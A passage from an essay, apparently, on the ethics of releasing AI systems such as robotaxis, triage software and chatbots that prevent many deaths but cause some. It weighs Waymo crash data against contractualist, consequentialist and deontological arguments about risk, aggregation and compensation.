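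The Austin result rests on two crashes, so it means very little. In San Francisco, the advantage is only half as large as in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026), a news site that campaigns for safer streets, suggests that inconsistent rules about which crashes reach the police may explain part of the difference. The human crash rate for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. The mix of cities does not distort the overall result much. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

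The IIHS study has too few crashes to show anything about some groups. Waymo cars were in three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the data are compatible with anything from a 62% reduction to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's later and much larger dataset looks far better for cyclists, though nobody outside the company has repeated that analysis. The IIHS study also included no deaths, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles.

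#### Empty cars

About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes (31 of 64) had nobody inside. Teoh and colleagues call the resulting drop in injuries a statistical bias, but add that having fewer people at risk may also be a real benefit. That depends on whether the empty miles add to total driving. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger.

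If half the miles are empty, each passenger mile requires two miles of driving. The crash rate per passenger mile is then about 2.56 per million, which is 37% below the human rate instead of 68%. In San Francisco it would be 3.12, higher than the human 2.40, although injury crashes would still be about half as common. This comparison is harsh on robotaxis, because human taxi drivers also drive empty and the human figures cover all vehicles. Still, it suggests that cities should count crashes per trip or per resident, as well as per mile, to find out whether robotaxis have made their streets safer.

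#### Did the cars improve through use?

Waymo's record also provides a rough test of RAND's main assumption. Its crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while its mileage more than quadrupled. With only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, chance could explain the fall. Looking at a longer period, Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies had found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, so 68% is not a dramatic change. They read these results as a sign that the company has kept its level of safety while moving into new areas. That is an achievement, but it is not the steep improvement in RAND's first scenario.

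The cars were also much safer than the average human driver before they came into wide use. Waymo's history is therefore closer to RAND's strict policies than to its permissive one. It is good evidence for releasing cars that crash about a third as often as people, but weak evidence for releasing cars that are only 10% safer than people and counting on further driving to improve them.

### Would a drug trial stop here?

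Jonathan Slotkin, an American neurosurgeon, argues that the evidence already creates a "public health imperative" to expand driverless cars quickly. In a *New York Times* essay quoted at length in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, he compares Waymo's record to a medical trial. Researchers stop a trial early if a treatment does unexpected harm, but also if it works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo. Slotkin thinks driverless cars have reached that point.

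Slotkin also thinks people judge the cars by the wrong standard. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic. This made the news, although no Waymo crashed and nobody was hurt. He says about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers. Most drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, he adds that a software update can quickly correct a fault such as passing stopped school buses, while human drivers keep doing it.

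In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter, initially signed by 18 other clinicians. According to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue*, the letter urges state and local governments to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that encourage driverless cars where the data support them. It criticises efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts and elsewhere. It also asks for standard federal reporting requirements for every company, because only Waymo publishes enough data to judge. Slotkin told Axios that neither he nor Topol is paid for this work or has a financial interest in a driverless-car company.

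The comparison with a trial is persuasive about the harm of delay, but it depends on the evidence being as good as a trial's. In a trial, researchers assign the treatment at random and normally set the rule for stopping before they see the results. Waymo chose its cities and roads, and the human drivers in the comparison drove on other roads and at other times. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas Waymo frequently updates its software, as Zipper notes.

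The benefit is also clearest for crashes with injuries, whereas Slotkin's essay starts with deaths. When Zipper wrote in January 2026, Waymo cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash, and human drivers at the average rate would have two or more deaths over that distance almost half the time. The deaths are therefore no evidence against the cars, but the record is not yet enough to show that the cars reduce deaths as much as injuries.

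Schneier sets Slotkin's argument beside the opposite one, from a writer of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as driverless cars have caused, and that a drug company could not excuse them by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. As a claim about trials, this is mostly wrong. Patients often die in cancer trials, and that counts against the drug only if more of them die with it than without it. But the writer is right that a company has to investigate and account for each death, whatever the totals.

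#### Who controls the data

The doctors' letter relied on a study by Waymo employees, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had not seen any unbiased, transparent analysis and did not have the raw data. Outside researchers classified the crashes in the IIHS study, which partly addresses this complaint. But they still relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily and on crash descriptions from the companies' own reports, nearly all of which had some text blacked out.

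The result would reverse only if Waymo had overstated its miles, or left out crashes, by a factor of about three. Relying on one company's data is a bigger problem when judging other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that no other company discloses the miles needed to calculate a crash rate. David Harkey, the institute's president, accepted that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but said that current data collection could not monitor a large expansion. A regulator who approved every robotaxi company based on Waymo's record would be guessing whether the others were safe.

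#### Which human driver

Human crash figures include crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Critics therefore object that beating the average driver is too easy, and Teoh and colleagues agree that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a car "safe". They consider it legitimate to compare the car with either an average driver or a careful one, but for different questions.

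A consequentialist should compare a robotaxi with whoever would otherwise have been driving. Comparing it with the average driver understates its benefit when it replaces a drunk driver and overstates it when it replaces a sober taxi driver. Suppose careful drivers crash half as often as average, or about 2.03 times per million miles. A Waymo would still crash 37% less often than they do. But a car only 10% safer than average, which is RAND's permissive threshold, would crash 80% more often than careful drivers, so using it to replace them would lead to more deaths. The choice of baseline therefore matters a good deal at RAND's threshold and much less for Waymo's current cars.

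#### Cheaper ways to save lives

Zipper's last objection is that even a large benefit would not make driverless cars the best road-safety policy. Devices that stop drivers from speeding, speed cameras, protected cycle lanes and better buses have already reduced crashes, and many of them are cheap. Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying in traffic. Zipper fears that politicians will use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to delay unpopular measures.

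This is a strong argument against spending public money on robotaxis or letting the federal government override cities that want to regulate them, but a weaker one for withholding them. Private companies pay for the cars, and a city that licenses them can still install speed cameras. Zipper accepts that many of these measures can go ahead together. His objection would support withholding robotaxis only if they displaced the cheaper measures. He raises this as a worry about what politicians might do, but gives no example of a city where it has happened.

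## Whether the system can be justified to each person

In the concentrated version of the triage example, the system saves 110 patients a year and causes 10 others to die, which a consequentialist counts as a net gain of 100 lives. But no single person experiences that net gain, and the survival of the 110 does not compensate the 10 who die. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons, and many of them think it rules out simply adding up gains and losses that fall on different people.

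The American philosopher John Taurek took the objection furthest. Suppose a rescuer can reach five people stranded on one rock or one person stranded on another, but not both. Fried calls this choice Taurek's dilemma in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* Taurek denied that the greater number is in itself a reason to save the five, and thought the rescuer might as well toss a coin, which gives all six the same chance. Each of the six stands to lose one life, and nobody stands to lose five. C. S. Lewis made a similar point about pain, which Rüger quotes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). If two people in a room have equally bad toothache, nobody in the room suffers twice as much.

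Followed strictly, this view would let a hospital toss a coin to choose between 300 deaths and 400. Few philosophers accept that, and the people at risk might not either. Fried observes that before anyone knows who will be on which rock, each person is five times as likely to be among the five as to be the one alone. They would all have reason to want a rule of saving the larger group.

### Which harms can be added together

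Scanlon lets the larger number break the tie when the strongest complaints on the two sides are equally serious, as when people will die either way. But he does not let many minor complaints add up to outweigh a serious one. In his best-known example, retold in Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021), a worker called Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks after an accident in a television transmitter room. The only way to help him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes while millions of people are watching. Scanlon concludes that the station must help Jones however many people are watching, because each viewer would miss only part of a match.

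Comparing complaints in pairs gives an awkward result when the weaker complaint is also grave. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) considers a choice between saving one person from death and saving a hundred from a slightly lesser harm, such as paralysis. The one person has the strongest complaint, so the rescuer would have to leave the hundred to be paralysed.

Limited aggregation avoids this by allowing complaints to be added together only if each is close enough in weight to the complaint on the other side. On this view, paralysis is close enough to death for a hundred cases to outweigh one death, but missing part of a football match is too minor for any number of cases to outweigh one person's electric shock. The view needs a cut-off between these two cases, and any exact cut-off looks arbitrary.

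Suppose a second hospital system only shortens queues. It serves 100 million patients a year, saves each of them ten minutes, and causes 10 deaths. The patients save about 1,900 years of waiting in total. If each person who died would have lived another 40 years, they lose 400 years of life in total. Counting in years is crude, since losing ten minutes of life is worse than spending ten minutes in a waiting room, but a consequentialist who counted this way would release the system. Under limited aggregation, the waiting does not count against a death at all, even if another billion patients had shorter waits.

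The triage system is easier to defend because there are deaths on both sides. Someone who accepts limited aggregation can add up the 110 deaths the system prevents and weigh them against the 10 it causes. A developer therefore has to show that the benefit is of the right kind as well as large enough. The deaths and serious injuries that robotaxis prevent can outweigh the injuries they cause, but cheaper rides cannot. Chatbots are harder to defend. On this view, help with homework and recipes could never justify a single suicide, even with hundreds of millions of users. Preventing other suicides could, but nobody can count how many a chatbot prevents.

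The view also seems to forbid most large projects, since they make life a little easier for many people and kill or injure a few. Scanlon himself thinks that a company may build new transmission towers to improve television reception, provided it takes adequate precautions, even though some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Fried argues that the difference between the two cases is knowledge, since we know that Jones is already in agony, while each construction worker only faces a risk.

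### Complaints before and after the harm

Contractualists disagree about how to judge the strength of a person's complaint. On the ex ante version, it depends on the risk the person faces when the decision is made, so a one-in-a-million risk of death gives someone a complaint only about a millionth as strong as a complaint against certain death. On the ex post version, it depends on the outcome. If it is practically certain that somebody will die, that person has a full-strength complaint, even though nobody yet knows who it will be. Scanlon originally held the ex post view, but Rüger notes that he has since changed his mind.

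The ex ante and ex post versions lead to opposite conclusions about the system that shortens queues. Each patient gains ten minutes and runs a 1 in 10 million risk of losing 40 years, an expected loss of about two minutes. Ex ante, most patients would be better off with the system. Ex post, ten people will lose those 40 years, and shorter queues can't justify that loss to them.

Even the ex ante answer assumes that patients have similar attitudes to risk. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that these attitudes differ and that some people could reasonably reject a level of risk that others accept. A patient who would rather wait ten minutes than run any extra risk of death is not obviously unreasonable.

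#### The concentrated version

A patient with the rare condition loses 0.0002 in safety if the hospitals use the system, and an ordinary patient loses about 0.000116 if they don't. The complaint against release is therefore about 1.7 times as strong as the complaint against withholding. If only the strongest individual complaint counts, an ex ante contractualist has to favour withholding the system, even though releasing it would increase total safety across all patients.

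This result is hard to believe because it does not depend on how many people have the condition. If only 50 people had it, their extra risk would amount to one death every hundred years. The strict ex ante view would still require hospitals to forgo saving about 110 lives every year to prevent that one death.

Limited aggregation changes the answer, because a gain of 0.000116 seems close enough to a loss of 0.0002 for the smaller complaints to count, and 950,000 of them outweigh 50,000 of the larger ones. But if the same ten extra deaths fell on only 500 patients, each would face an added risk of 2 in 100, about 180 times what an ordinary patient gains, and it would be much less clear that the ordinary patients' gains should still count. A contractualist who accepts limited aggregation therefore has to ask how much worse off each member of the harmed group becomes, as well as how many of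 them die.

#### The scattered version

Here release lowers every patient's risk, so nobody has an ex ante complaint against it and everybody has one against withholding.

An ex post contractualist must consider the 50 patients who die but would have lived under the nurses. Each has the most serious kind of complaint, but so does each of the 150 who would die if the hospitals withheld the system. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a similar case, in which ambulances that ignore traffic rules kill one person for every two they save. The strongest complaint against either policy is about death, so the second life saved can break the tie. By the same reasoning, the 150 outweigh the 50, and hospitals may release the system.

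The same reasoning also allows release in the concentrated version, where 110 deaths outweigh 10. Philosophers usually treat the ex post view as stricter than the ex ante view, and for the queue-shortening system it is. But when people die whether the system is released or withheld, the ex post view can permit what the strict ex ante view forbids. That result depends on the tie-breaking argument, which some contractualists reject. Without it, an ex post contractualist faces equally strong complaints on both sides and has no way to choose between them.

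### Frick's vaccines

The philosopher Johann Frick has given one of the fullest defences of the ex ante view. At its centre is an example from Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, that his critics have discussed at length. A virus will kill a million children unless health officials vaccinate them, and the officials can produce only one vaccine. Rüger sets out three possibilities:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
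- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom the officials can already name because of a known genetic trait.

About 1,000 children die under either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. An ex post contractualist considers death under either vaccine worse than paralysis, and so chooses Vaccine 1. Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, but Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3.

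The argument begins with one child, Ann. Suppose that her life in full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, and their interests do not conflict at this stage, so it is hard to see why treating a million of them at once should change the answer. If Ann dies, the officials can say they did what was best for her on the evidence they had, but they could not say this to the 1,000 named children under Vaccine 3.

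One worry is that people can agree in advance to terrible things if the odds are good enough. Suppose a country picked a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. The research might cure so many diseases that everyone's prospects improved. Frick responds with a decomposition test, which Suikkanen and Steuwer both describe. If a policy involves several voluntary actions, each action must be justifiable to each person when someone performs it. Drawing the names might pass this test, but experimenting on an unwilling person who was picked fails it, because that person no longer has anything to gain from the lottery.

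The philosopher Frances Kamm makes a similar distinction in a pair of cases that Fried discusses. A town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But it may not fit the ambulances with a device that stops the driver from braking for a pedestrian in the road, even when braking would mean that the five patients die. The pedestrian has no reason to accept being run over, even though they had good reason to accept the policy.

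In a hospital, the test would apply again whenever a patient joined the queue. If a nurse can see that the system has ranked someone with clear signs of a heart attack too low, the hospital cannot justify the ranking to that patient by saying that the system improved their odds at the time the hospital bought it. If developers later discover that some group of patients is at greater risk, continuing to use the system on that group is a new decision, which hospitals also have to justify to the group's members.

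### Victims nobody has identified

Rüger thinks Frick's view gives too much importance to whether anyone knows who the victims are. Suppose the officials test all million children before using Vaccine 3, find that 1,000 have the fatal trait, and then lose the records of which ones. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, just as with Vaccine 2. The ex ante argument for Vaccine 2 therefore also supports Vaccine 3, although losing the records doesn't change which children will die.

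The ex ante view can also excuse people from helping others when doing so would cause them only modest harm. In an example by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that Suikkanen repeats, 100 labourers are about to work in a field that contains an unexploded mine, which will seriously injure one of them. Only one person can remove the mine, and she would catch pneumonia doing it. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. But each labourer has only a 1 in 100 chance of being injured, so on the ex ante view each labourer's complaint is a tenth as strong as hers, and she may leave the mine where it is.

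In Rüger's main counterexample, a villain puts 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and the rest of heavy glass. He offers a choice of whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which would kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which would leave the people in them slightly but permanently disfigured. If the boxes are transparent, a contractualist saves the person in the ordinary box. If they are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being that person. Suppose a life with the disfigurement is worth 9.5 out of 10. Each hostage's expected value is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so an ex ante contractualist has to let him kill the person in the ordinary box.

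The result also depends on how many hostages there are. With n people in heavy boxes, shooting at the ordinary box is better for each hostage in advance if

10n > 10 + 9.5n

which is true when n is more than 20. With 19 people in heavy boxes, the ex ante view saves the person in the ordinary one, and with 25 it does not. Yet neither the death nor any of the disfigurements becomes worse as boxes are added. This is close to the kind of summing that contractualists set out to avoid.

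The triage developer could exploit the same feature. If hospitals never checked which patients had the rare condition, then as far as anyone knew, each patient's risk would fall from 4 to 3 in 10,000. The ex ante complaint would disappear, but the same ten people would still die. Frick can partly answer this, because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would cost more than anyone could reasonably be expected to spend. The condition is already in the patients' records, so a hospital has no such excuse. But if detecting the condition required a very expensive test, patients who had it would lose their complaint because of the price.

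### The luckless and the doomed

Steuwer agrees that ignorance should not weaken a complaint, but does not accept the ex post view. He works through several cases, most of them from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In each, a comet is bringing a disease that will kill millions, and the government has two ways to stop it. Under the first, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, would lose a leg. The second would expose 40 million Californians to a danger that gives each a 1 in 40 million risk of death. The cases differ in how this danger works.

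| Case | The danger in California | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Dust kills the one person with a certain genetic predisposition | 100% | 1 |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel drops a ball on one person at random | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | A separate gun points at each person, and each has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | A gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of becoming toxic and killing everyone | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

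Steuwer distinguishes doomed victims, whose fate is already settled when the government acts, from luckless ones, who had a real chance of escaping. In Dust, he thinks the government should choose the option in which Bob Johnson loses his leg, because the dust is already certain to kill a particular Californian, who has a full complaint whether or not anyone knows who it is. In Wheel, nobody is doomed until the ball falls. Each Californian faces only a tiny risk, and none of them is entitled to avoid so small a risk if Bob Johnson would lose his leg as a result. The government may therefore expose California to the risk in Wheel, Guns and Gas.

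Steuwer supports his argument with a wartime story that may not be true. Airmen at an Allied base in the Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of the planes would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have had to fly. Twice as many airmen would have survived, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks it did so because the plan would have sent half of the airmen to certain death.

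Steuwer also argues that the ex post view makes the answer depend on who makes the decision. Suppose a water pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a chemical can prevent this but gives each person a 1 in 40 million risk of death. If the state uses the chemical, somebody will probably die. Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents, so the chance of a death there is about 1%. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by the chance that anyone dies might allow each county to use the chemical but forbid the state from using it, although every resident faces the same risk either way. The queue-shortening system raises the same problem. A hospital with 100,000 patients a year would have a 1% chance of a death, while a developer that supplied a thousand such hospitals would be almost certain to cause some deaths.

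Whether an AI system's victims are luckless or doomed depends on how it fails. Steuwer counts ordinary car accidents as bad luck because nothing about a person's life so far settles that a car will hit them, and the same seems true of robotaxi crashes. But if a triage system always gives the same answer to the same symptoms, its mistake about a patient is already settled when that patient arrives, so its victims are closer to doomed. On Steuwer's view, the triage system could therefore be harder to justify than robotaxis, even if both caused the same number of deaths.

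It is hard to say how much stricter. When the developer releases the system, it is not yet settled who will fall ill next year, so the system's victims may still count as luckless. Nurses may also reliably miss certain patients, in which case withholding the system dooms people as well. Rüger doubts that the distinction should matter at all, partly because it is unclear whether physical events are ever a matter of chance. Steuwer replies that the relevant facts are those about people and their actions, not those about particles, and that an outcome is open until the relevant facts settle it. By that standard, the result of a coin toss is open until someone tosses the coin.

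### Named victims and statistical ones

The ex ante view generally puts known victims ahead of statistical ones, people we expect to be harmed but cannot name. Frick illustrates this with a miner trapped underground. The mine's owners can spend money on rescuing him, or on safety measures that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. The safety measures would save two lives on average. But the ex ante view favours the rescue, because the trapped miner faces almost certain death without it, while the safety measures would cut each of the other miners' risk by only two percentage points.

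The difficulty comes with larger numbers. With a million other miners, the safety measures would save 20,000 lives, and the strongest single complaint would still be the trapped miner's. Frick accepts that the rescue would then be wrong, and says that contractualism must be combined with other principles, such as concern for people's overall well-being. Rüger objects that a theory is not worth much by itself if its defenders can turn to consequentialism whenever the theory gives the wrong answer. Steuwer is more comfortable with exceptions. Many deontologists already allow them to avert a catastrophe, and he sees no reason why contractualists should not do the same.

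This argument does not support withdrawing an AI system because one of its victims has become well known. The trapped miner has a strong claim because the owners can still save him. Once a robotaxi has hit a pedestrian, the company may owe that person an investigation and compensation, but taking its cars off the road would not undo the injury. Withdrawing them would protect only future victims, who are just as anonymous as the people the cars would save.

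Suikkanen tries to handle these cases within contractualism by letting people complain about both the harm they suffer and the risk they lived under. If someone plays Russian roulette on another person and the gun does not fire, the victim can still complain about the risk. If it fires, the victim can complain about the harm as well. With the vaccines, a child who dies under Vaccine 2 can complain of death and of a 1 in 1,000 risk of it. A child paralysed by Vaccine 1 can complain of the paralysis and of having been certain to suffer it. Suikkanen argues that the paralysed child's combined complaint can be stronger, so his view allows Vaccine 2 while still judging complaints ex post.

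Applied to triage, the view distinguishes the two versions without counting how many people are affected. In the scattered version, someone who dies after the system is released had faced a risk of 3 in 10,000, while someone who dies under nurse triage had faced a risk of 4 in 10,000. The second person has the stronger complaint, which favours release. In the concentrated version, a patient with a rare condition who dies after release had faced a risk of 6 in 10,000, while nobody under nurse triage faced more than 4 in 10,000, which favours withholding.

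This approach has two problems. In the vaccine case, it seems to count the paralysis twice, once as a harm and once as a risk of 100%. Suikkanen also leaves open how much weight to give risk, and argues that some weighting will fit whatever conclusions turn out to be right. That protects the view from counterexamples, but people who disagree about releasing a system could each choose a weighting that supports their own side.

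### Fried's dilemma

Fried thinks that no intermediate view can work. If complaints are judged ex post, almost any useful activity is forbidden, because it will eventually kill somebody who could have objected. She calls this "moral gridlock", a term she borrows from John Broome. In the case of AI, withholding a system is forbidden too, because the people who will die without it can object just as strongly. If complaints are judged ex ante, and the risks are spread evenly, everyone will want whatever gives them the best prospects. That is roughly what produces the best total, so contractualists end up adding people's interests together after all.

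Many contractualists try to avoid this problem by judging certain harms ex post, by their outcomes, and mere risks ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand. Fried replies that this distinction depends on how we describe an action. If a vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people receive it, we can describe the programme as almost certain not to kill any particular patient or as likely to kill about ten people. Even shooting at someone's head is not quite certain to kill, because the gun may misfire. Fried thinks we respond so differently to certain harm mainly because an imminent death is vivid and horrifying, which is understandable but a poor basis for general principles.

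In the scattered version of the triage example, ex ante contractualists and consequentialists both favour release for nearly the same reason, which supports Fried's argument. In the concentrated version, an ex ante contractualist who counts only the strongest complaint disagrees with a consequentialist. Fried accepts that giving special weight to people who face much greater risks than others is a real and desirable alternative to summing. She thinks it rarely matters in practice, because we usually do not know who those people are.

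AI may make such cases more common. A hospital might never learn that its nurses were worse at assessing one group of patients. A developer can test its software on any group for which it has enough data, and may find unequal error rates before release. Contractualists would then more often raise considerations that the consequentialist's sum leaves out. But Fried also suspects that they will give up their principle when following it would do too much harm, and the example of the 50 patients suggests that she is right. Hardly anyone would sacrifice about 110 lives a year to prevent one death every hundred years. Limited aggregation explains why not, but only by giving weight to the number of people affected.

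### What the victims are owed

Paying the people a system harms might make it easier to justify to them. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot give a good account of what such payments would have to look like. In his example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of serious injury from a falling piece of an aeroplane. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm.

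Suppose $500,000 would make up for the injury. The airlines could pay that amount to each person who is hit, or pay 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk and nothing afterwards. With ten expected injuries, each scheme would cost about $5 million. To a risk-neutral person, each is worth 50 cents beforehand, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to insist on compensation after the injury. If the airlines offered a dollar in advance, everyone at risk would have reason to prefer the advance payment. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost an arm, that he has already received all he was owed.

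Ex ante contractualists could reply that most people dislike risk and would prefer the insurance. Endörfer answers that people would still choose a payment in advance if it were large enough. Ex ante contractualists could also say that everyone has a duty to help an injured person, whatever the airlines agreed to pay. Endörfer argues that if this duty only requires taking Jeb to hospital, it leaves him much worse off than he need be. But if it requires giving Jeb as much help as the $500,000 would provide, Endörfer argues, an ex post contractualist could allow air travel too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage.

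On the ex post view, full compensation removes Jeb's complaint and so makes air travel permissible. This avoids much of Fried's gridlock. Compensation does not make every act permissible, however. In Endörfer's example, someone points a partly loaded gun at another person's legs, pulls the trigger and pays for any injury. This would still be wrong because of how it treats the victim. Nothing can compensate a dead person, so when an activity kills someone, the ex post view forbids it unless it prevents comparable harms to more people. The view therefore permits the triage system but not the queue-shortening system.

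Hospitals might still owe something to the families of the dead, but in the scattered version they would not know which 50 of the 300 families to pay. If the right amount were $1 million per family, the hospitals could give each of the 300 families a sixth of it. The total would be correct, but most of the money would go to families whose relatives would have died anyway, and the families of those the system killed would get only a sixth of what they were owed. Like Jeb's 50 cents, that payment is discounted by the chance that the system did any harm. Paying all 300 families in full would cost $300 per patient, across a million patients, instead of $50. A patient who had to pay the extra $250 would have a much weaker complaint than a family that lost a relative and received a sixth of what it was owed, so an ex post contractualist should favour paying every family in full.

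## Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Contractualists usually give equal weight to the complaints of a patient who dies because of the system and a patient who dies because hospitals did not have it. Many deontologists think the first death is harder to justify. In a pair of cases by Philippa Foot, a rescuer is driving to save five people from drowning. She may drive past another person who needs help, even if that person dies, but she may not run over someone trapped on the road, even if there is no other way to reach the five.

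This gives a simple argument for withholding an AI system. A developer that releases the scattered version of the triage system kills 50 people, while one that withholds it only lets 150 people die. If killing is much worse than letting die, saving three times as many people may not be enough to justify release. A deontologist who thinks the constraint is absolute would withhold the system however many people it would save. One who allows exceptions must also decide how many lives saved would justify each life taken, because the distinction between doing and allowing doesn't specify a ratio.

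### Does the developer kill anyone?

Other people act between the developer's decision and a death. A hospital buys the triage system, a nurse follows its ranking, and a patient with an unusual heart attack waits too long. Someone else's free and informed choice often seems to relieve the first person of responsibility, as when a shop sells a kitchen knife and the customer commits a murder with it. But the murderer misuses the knife, whereas the hospital uses the triage system as the developer intended. A company that sells brakes it knows will sometimes fail cannot excuse itself by saying that motorists chose to drive. If the developer disclosed the failure rate, the hospital shares the responsibility and must also ask whether it is killing people. Waymo has no such buyer for its robotaxis, because it both develops the software and runs the taxis.

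A better objection is that the triage system does not kill the 50 patients. They die of conditions it failed to spot, just as other patients die of conditions that nurses miss. But the 50 would have lived if the hospital had left triage to its nurses, and taking away someone's protection can amount to killing them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that this depends partly on who was providing the protection. A stranger who switches off a patient's ventilator kills the patient, while a doctor who stops treatment she was providing herself may only let the patient die. A hospital that replaces its nurses' judgement with software is changing the help it gives, so it is more like the doctor.

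Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, make a similar remark about hospitals that switch to a cheaper and slightly less accurate diagnostic tool. For simplicity they treat this as harming patients, but suggest that the hospital may instead be withholding a benefit. If that is right, the distinction between doing and allowing gives little reason to withhold a triage system, because people die for lack of help whether or not it is used.

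A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian is a much clearer case of doing harm, because the car creates the danger. A chatbot can fail to prevent harm by overlooking a user's despair, or it can contribute to a suicide by explaining a method, although the user's own act comes in between. The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it therefore counts more heavily against robotaxis than against triage software, even though robotaxis have some of the best evidence of preventing injuries.

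### Harm that nobody intends

Many deontologists also distinguish harm that people intend from harm that they only foresee. According to the traditional doctrine of double effect, an act with a bad effect can be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent does not intend the bad effect as an end or as a means, and the good effect is important enough. The surgeon who kills one patient to save five fails the second condition, because the plan depends on taking that patient's organs. The triage developer meets it, because the system would work even better if all 50 patients survived.

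This answers the comparison with the surgeon, but not the one with Foot's rescuer, who does not need the trapped person's death either. She would be glad if he survived, yet running him over still seems wrong. A developer can point out that the rescuer knows whom she is about to kill, while the developer exposes many people to a small risk, as vaccination programmes do. That difference is real, but it is unrelated to intention.

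Intention matters more when a developer releases a system partly to learn from its mistakes. In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing there. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, quote a man whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit: "I do not want to be their real-world mistake." The company needed its cars to cover miles, not to crash, so it did not intend to hurt anyone. But if a developer expects its system to improve because engineers will study the failures, the failures are part of the plan. Releasing a system that is already much safer than people can be justified without this expected improvement, but RAND's case for releasing cars only 10% safer than people partly relies on it.

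### Who would be letting people die

Failing to prevent harm can be as bad as causing it when someone has a duty to prevent it. For example, a parent who lets their child starve cannot excuse it by saying they took no action to harm the child.

A developer that has never sold its system may have a general duty to save lives when it can do so without much sacrifice, but no patient has a special claim on its help. Its position changes once hospitals rely on the system. If they have moved their triage nurses to other work, switching off the software overnight leaves patients worse off than if the developer had never sold it.

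A hospital already owes its patients competent care, so if it turns down a system that would save 100 of them, it cannot easily defend itself by saying that it only let them die. A regulator that bans the system does more than fail to help, because it stops hospitals that want to use it. It is like someone who holds back a swimmer trying to reach a drowning child. The regulator can reply that it also has to protect the people the system would kill.

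British law requires regulators to consider both causing harm and failing to prevent it. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation, says the official safety principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer than they would otherwise be. A regulator with that second aim must consider the deaths that banned vehicles would have prevented. A developer might be morally free to withhold a life-saving system even where a regulator would need a strong reason to ban it.

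### A right not to be put at risk

A developer who releases a system with known failures exposes people to risk, and some philosophers think this can wrong them even if no harm follows. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before imposing that risk is itself a violation. Judith Jarvis Thomson called risks that never turn into harm "pure risks".

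Maheshwari and Nyholm review several accounts of what makes imposing a pure risk wrong. Aaron James appeals to people's interest in controlling their own exposure to danger. Rahul Kumar argues that a drunk driver wrongs a pedestrian by failing to keep the risk within limits the pedestrian is entitled to expect. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying traps in someone's path, which takes away safe options even if the person never steps on a trap.

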